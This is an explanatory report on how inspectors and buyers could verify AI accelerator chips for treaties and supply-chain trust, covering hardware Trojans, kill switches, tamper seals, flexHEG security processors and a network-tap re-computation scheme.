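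Unique identifiers help the verifier confirm that the chip in the laboratory is the one it selected. A serial number is easy to read, but someone may be able to copy it. The secret key in an H100's fuses is harder to copy unless someone extracts it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone with an extracted key could fake a chip's location. The same key could also make a substitute chip pass for the original. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken every hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, that it had obtained. If the suspect is the chip's designer, it may not need to steal a key, because whoever installs the keys could give two chips the same one.

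Physical seals avoid this dependence on the designer. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter, whose flakes settle in a random pattern that is hard to reproduce. An inspector photographs the pattern and compares the photograph with the seal at the next visit. The seal has to sit where nobody can remove the chip without disturbing it. A laser examination requires taking off the cooler, which could break the seal, so inspectors would have to reseal each chip they return.

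Checking a seal is much quicker than imaging a chip. If an inspector can check 1,000 seals a year, the rate Shavit assumes for chip inspections, 26 inspectors could check about 25,900 in a year. In a fleet of 100,000, that would give a 95% chance of catching a prover who had broken ten seals, provided the damage was visible. However, a state might be able to open and restore a seal without visible damage. Harack and colleagues consider reliable tamper evidence very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend enough time and money.

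Cameras can monitor the chips between visits. Baker suggests them for data centres, storage facilities and transport, and Scher and Thiergart would combine them with chip counts to check that no chips leave. A camera can record a technician replacing an accelerator, but it can't show whether the new one contains a Trojan. The prover may also try to tamper with the video, and Harack and colleagues warn that sensor feeds can have vulnerabilities.

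Custody records extend this protection back towards the factory. Shavit proposes recording every transfer, from the finished wafer to the packaged chip and its final owner, and holding the last recorded holder responsible if anything goes missing. The concentration of production makes this more practical, since fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips against such records from manufacture to destruction. Good records would make it much harder for a middleman to swap chips, but they would not protect against a factory that altered the chips before the first entry.

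Chips already in use are a problem for any such scheme. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to verify the owners and locations of many of them retroactively. That would establish where an H20 is now, but not who had access to it on the way there. Sealing it today would preserve any Trojan it already contains.

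## What a verifier would need, and designs that ask less of the chip

Seals and custody records can help protect a chip from later tampering, but someone first has to show that it has no hidden functions. Laser imaging can help show this only if the designer gives the verifier access to its design files and signing keys, and the data-centre operator gives access to the chips. Two rival governments may also have to agree on who runs the microscope. Researchers who study AI treaties mostly doubt that anyone will grant all this for a leading chip. Several would leave the chip unexamined and put the trusted hardware elsewhere.

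### What each kind of access costs

Baker and colleagues divide hardware checking into four steps: the designer discloses the design, the verifier confirms that real chips match it, experts test it for weaknesses, and the parties fix or work around any weaknesses found. For chips from an untrusted supplier, the verifier would confirm the match by stripping and scanning a random sample, overseeing manufacture, or both. Laser imaging adds further requirements, because the researchers who used it to find Trojans on FPGAs needed bare silicon, modified circuit boards and a stopped clock. The table lists these requirements.

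| What the verifier needs | Who controls it | What granting it costs them | What it lets the verifier say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample chips | Buyer or data-centre operator | About $30,000 for each H100 that does not survive | These chips match the reference, and so do most of the others if the sample is large and random |
| Packages that open, and boards suited to imaging | Chip and board manufacturers | Extra engineering, and chips that may not return to service | The laser reached these parts of the die |
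| Design files | Designer and its suppliers of circuit blocks | Trade secrets | The factory built this design and, after a review, the design has no undeclared functions |
| Firmware | Designer | Trade secrets, and a new review for every update | This version has no undeclared functions |
| A way to hold the chip in a known state | Designer | Access that could also help a thief extract keys or data | The image shows idle circuits in a state that matches the reference |
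| A laboratory both sides accept | Both sides | Money, time and some exposure of secrets and methods | The other side has reason to believe the result |
| Rules on disclosure | Both sides and their governments | The verifier learns less, and the prover cannot suppress a bad result | The chip passed or failed, without details of its design |

No row is much use alone, and each has a drawback. A company like Nvidia would probably lose the most by sharing its design files. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss may be smaller than it looks, partly because customers would value a chip they could trust, and partly because thieves have reportedly taken many leading AI chip designs already. But past thefts are unlikely to persuade Nvidia to hand over its next design.

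Checking the files takes a lot of computing. Reviewers could run the design software again to confirm that a layout follows from the source description, but the software can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design and may not produce the same layout twice. They could instead work backwards from the layout to the circuit.

A verifier can strip chips faster by using up more of them. For a chip with 100 layers, Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could take 100 copies, strip each to a different layer and scan them all at once. For H100s, that would use up $3 million worth of chips, not counting duplicates to average out noise. The method would also work only if the copies were identical, which nobody can prove.

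A designer normally keeps the power to sign new firmware, so it could undo a certificate the day after the verifier issued it. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to cancel the designer's key and give the verifier the right to approve firmware. A Chinese buyer would like this because Nvidia could no longer add a kill switch through an update. But Nvidia also couldn't fix security flaws without the buyer's approval, and any backdoor in the circuits or the permanent boot code would remain. For attestation, the verifier would need expected values from a source other than the designer. The two sides might produce these together by emulating a proper start-up on hardware that protects both sides' secrets.

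The laboratory is the least developed item on the list. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, where sensitive computations can run without either side seeing the other's data. An imaging laboratory could be run the same way, but images are harder to keep secret than computations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a test could return only "pass" or "fail", and so reveal very little. But in the German electron-microscope experiment, the software raised hundreds of false alarms on four small chips, and anyone who checked such alarms on an accelerator would see parts of the design.

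### Three users with different needs

The cost of access depends on whom the verifier suspects and who has to believe the result.

| | Foreign buyer | Treaty inspector | Government checking its own suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main suspect | the designer | the data-centre operator, perhaps with the designer's help | the factory or a middleman |
| Statement wanted | the chip has no undeclared functions | the required function is present and works | the factory built what the designer ordered |
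| Chips to examine | a few, if the suspicion concerns the whole product | many, chosen at random | a few for a change to every chip, many for swapped chips |
| Design files | the designer has reasons to refuse | needed for the required function and everything connected to it | the designer can share them under contract |
| Who must believe the result | the buyer | both governments | the government itself |

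China's regulator, which fears that Nvidia's H20 may contain a kill switch, can get hold of the chips and has to convince only itself, unless it wants to accuse Nvidia in public. But it lacks the design files, the firmware and a way to hold the chip in a known state, all of which Nvidia controls.

Published proposals give such a buyer some reason to worry. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware. One is remote disablement, in which a chip slows down or stops if someone withholds its licence. Ansari considers the main objection political, because remote disablement would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, leverage that importing states will resist. Such proposals are not evidence that any chip on sale works this way.

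A treaty inspector may be looking for the same function that a chip's buyer fears. Suppose an agreement requires every accelerator to contain a circuit that checks a licence, and the inspector suspects an operator has disabled it. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of problem in their survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. They say securing the supply chain could require both sides to evaluate chip designs and test finished chips for the required mechanisms. Inspectors would also visit data centres to confirm that a random sample of the declared chips is there.

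Confirming that a known circuit is present is easier than ruling out unknown ones, because the inspector knows where to look and can scan a small area in hours. But Baker and colleagues warn that a security circuit could be a decoy with no real control over the rest of the chip. The inspector therefore also has to check the circuit's wiring, which laser images show poorly. The operator will also want the chips back in working order, so the inspector cannot thin them to get sharper images.

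**A government checking its own supply chain.** A US agency that buys Nvidia accelerators may trust Nvidia but worry about a foreign factory or a middleman. Nvidia could share its design files under contract and help stop the chip's clock, and a laboratory with security-cleared staff could image the chip. Comparing the images with Nvidia's files can expose what a factory or middleman changed, so laser imaging suits this user best. The remaining obstacles are mostly physical, such as the size of the transistors and the time a scan takes.

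This government also has alternatives to imaging. Baker and colleagues mention the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible way to use a designer and factory that the verifier trusts. If the government operates the chips itself, it can buy from several suppliers and run the same computation on each device. A backdoor that corrupted only one supplier's results would then produce a mismatch.

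### Building the chip together

Harack and colleagues argue that advanced chips are very hard to verify unless the parties build them cooperatively. Each side would check the chip during design and manufacture, so neither could easily add a hidden circuit, and inspecting the finished chip would matter much less.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to verifying how leading chips are made. TSMC and Nvidia stay ahead of their competitors partly through trade secrets, which outsiders could learn by watching production closely. Harack and colleagues expect the companies to resist strongly, as would their home governments, which would see a military risk as well as an economic one. Verifying production without revealing these secrets is still an open problem. A solution would let the parties build verification functions into the fastest chips.

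Any such effort would have to start long before a treaty. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, relied on a device that let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet facility. Work on the treaty's verification equipment began years before the signing. Preparing AI chips for verification may take even longer. Ansari cites an estimate that new on-chip functions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

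Cooperative production also comes too late for the H20, which was designed and made without the Chinese regulator. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about jointly building simple monitoring devices in factories that use older processes. These devices would sit outside the AI chip.

### A trusted processor beside an untrusted chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the best-known design of this type. Its main proponent is James Petrie, who also designed the embedded off-switch. In Ansari's description, a second processor sits next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. It can count the chip's computations and produce verifiable records of a training run. If sensors detect a break-in, the processor erases its secret keys and may also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

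Petrie and colleagues recommend open designs for the security processor, so that anyone can check its logic. Harack and colleagues point out that the AI chip can stay outside the trusted part, because the verifier relies on a record of what goes in and out and does not need to know what every transistor does. The approach could therefore work with chips already in use, including those too complex to inspect after manufacture.

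Imaging might be more useful on the security processor than on the accelerator. Scher and Thiergart note that this processor can be much slower and simpler than an AI chip, so a factory could presumably make it on an older process. Researchers have used both lasers and electron microscopes to find small changes on 28 nm chips. An open design would also give the verifier a reference that does not rely on the prover's claims. According to Ansari, though, nobody has yet fabricated a flexHEG or tested one against physical attacks.

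Estimates of how long this would take differ. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for production in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Ansari quotes Petrie and colleagues, who are confident that some version is feasible but say that early ones may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection "could take several years". The estimates are compatible if the early version only has to stop companies, but a treaty between rival states would need the stronger one.

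Putting all the trust in one processor also creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much speed would be lost by passing all of a chip's data through that processor. Each side would still need assurance that the other had not put a backdoor in the processor or its enclosure.

A buyer who fears a kill switch would gain little from a flexHEG, because it can work as one. Its operating licences expire, and the chip stops if nobody renews them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that certain operations could require approval from all or most of a group of governments, which would at least prevent any one government from acting alone. Ansari notes that no one has implemented a detailed design for this.

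### Evidence of tampering

Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI does not have to be tamper-proof, and that the right standard depends on the attacker:

- **Companies** trying to avoid fees or reporting rules will mostly look for flaws in software and firmware.
- **Well-funded groups outside government** could also attack a chip physically, for example by disturbing its voltage while it checks a licence.
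- **States** have laboratories that can edit a finished circuit with an ion beam or read signals directly from its wires.

For companies and non-state groups, protection only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Ansari does not expect protection to stop a state from altering a chip, but wants the attack to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Such attacks are also hard to carry out at scale, since a laboratory would have to edit thousands of chips one at a time. Nuclear inspections work in a similar way. The IAEA can make it hard for a government to hide that it has diverted uranium, though it cannot physically prevent the diversion.

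This standard suits the treaty inspector, who is checking whether someone has altered existing chips. It works only if inspectors can find the evidence, and seals have the same weakness. Ansari's feasibility ratings are one author's judgement based on published work, without new tests.

Evidence of tampering cannot protect the buyer from a kill switch in the original design. Ansari recognises this problem and says the more serious threat from states is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, because it can affect an entire production run.

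### Six layers of checks

To avoid relying on any single device, Baker and colleagues drew on 18 interviews with experts and described six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external equipment, with one tapping the network and the other using sensors to measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

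Each of the six layers should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, the violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because the layers can fail together. For example, a small group of loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

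Baker and colleagues expect the layers that use chips or external devices to be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They are especially wary of security features inside AI chips, because nobody can repair most circuit flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The layers that rely on people could be in use much sooner, but it is hard to say how well they would work.

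The six layers concern the use of chips, so most of them would not reveal a dormant function. Evidence from people is the exception, because engineers have to design a kill switch, and one of them might talk or an intelligence agency might obtain their documents. A buyer cannot easily arrange interviews with a foreign chip designer's staff, but such evidence could expose a switch that is invisible under any microscope. Silence from the staff would be weak evidence that no switch exists.

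### Recording the network instead of imaging the chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, goes furthest in avoiding reliance on the chip. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to building processors or AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

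Cankaya assumes that two states have agreed on rules for AI, such as running only approved models. The prover owns and operates the data centre, and may have the help of its government and every company in the country. The verifier may be trying to steal the prover's secrets. The system would work as follows:

1. The parties put a group of servers inside a physical boundary, so that it can communicate only through monitored cables. For servers that answer users' requests, a group might contain a few hundred accelerators.
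2. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and calculates hashes of it. Only the hashes go to the verifier, who cannot read the data from them. The prover keeps the data or a way to reproduce it.
3. Some time afterwards, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
4. These computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the AI computation, and compare the result with what the servers originally sent.
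5. They then check whether the computation followed the rules, and release only a short result in a format agreed beforehand.

At least three separate clusters do the checking, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Nothing leaves until the clusters' answers agree, so the parties do not need a processor they all trust.

The parties need to share some hardware, but it can be very simple. A basic optical splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect with a microscope. The prover uses one to see exactly what the tap sends, and recalculates the hashes to check that no secrets are leaving with them. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light, so the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back before it reaches the verifier. The verifier's device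 receives a copy to confirm that the contents have not changed.

The fast accelerators that repeat the computations do not need to be trusted either. A small trusted device sends an accelerator the inputs, then compares the accelerator's answer with the result the prover claimed. A compromised accelerator cannot fake a match because it never receives the claimed result.

Repeating an AI computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya would have the prover record the type of hardware, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the servers processed together. Other hardware could then reproduce the rounding, which Cankaya has demonstrated with a small language model of four billion parameters.

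Mathematical proofs might eventually replace the checking clusters. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but producing one is still slow. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100.

### What the record can establish

If the system worked as intended, it could show which model handled a given request, on which group of servers and roughly when, and could distinguish training from ordinary use. Judging whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose is harder, and Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the sampled data inside the isolated clusters. Because the checks are random, the verifier could estimate an upper limit on the share of false records without repeating every computation.

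The taps would miss work whose results never cross a monitored cable. An operator could try to send results out by radio, through the power lines or as sound. Cankaya does not expect to block these channels completely, but aims to use filters, enclosures and jamming to limit them to less than a few thousand bits per second. The verifier could also fill a group's memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it, which would leave no room for a hidden program. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the storage drives.

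The system has to deter cheating more than prevent it. A state that wants to keep its violation secret has to avoid detection every time, so even occasional checks can make cheating not worth the risk. But a mismatch might also come from a software error or a cosmic ray, and a cheater could claim that it did. The parties would need to agree on how to investigate mismatches, and Cankaya leaves that procedure open.

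Cankaya sets ambitious targets for the equipment, which should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to deploy. For H100s, 1% would be about $300 per chip. Nobody has built the full system, and some of its parts do not exist yet, including a hardwired version of the device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The system also replaces inspection of the silicon with close control of the building, including its entrances, its cables and everyone who touches the equipment.

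### Why a buyer could still fear a shutdown

Cankaya's system protects a verifier against the owner of the chips. In the H20 dispute, the owners are Chinese companies and the suspect is Nvidia, which does not operate their data centres. The owners already know what they use the chips for, but they want to know what the chips might do on someone else's command. A dormant kill switch could go years without leaving a trace in network records.

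An owner who controls every cable and blocks radio signals could keep a simple shutdown command from reaching the chip. But the trigger could also be a value hidden in a user's request or a training file, which the chip has to process. It could arrive in a driver update, or be a timer that needs no message.

Isolation could set off some kill switches, such as Petrie's embedded off-switch, which stops the chip when its licence runs out. A buyer could look for such a switch by running a chip in isolation, but would find it only if the licence ran out during the test.

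Re-computation is more promising against a Trojan that corrupts results than against a kill switch, which would give no sign before the shutdown. If the owner repeated a sample of the work on another supplier's hardware, a mismatch could reveal the corruption before it ruined a long training run.
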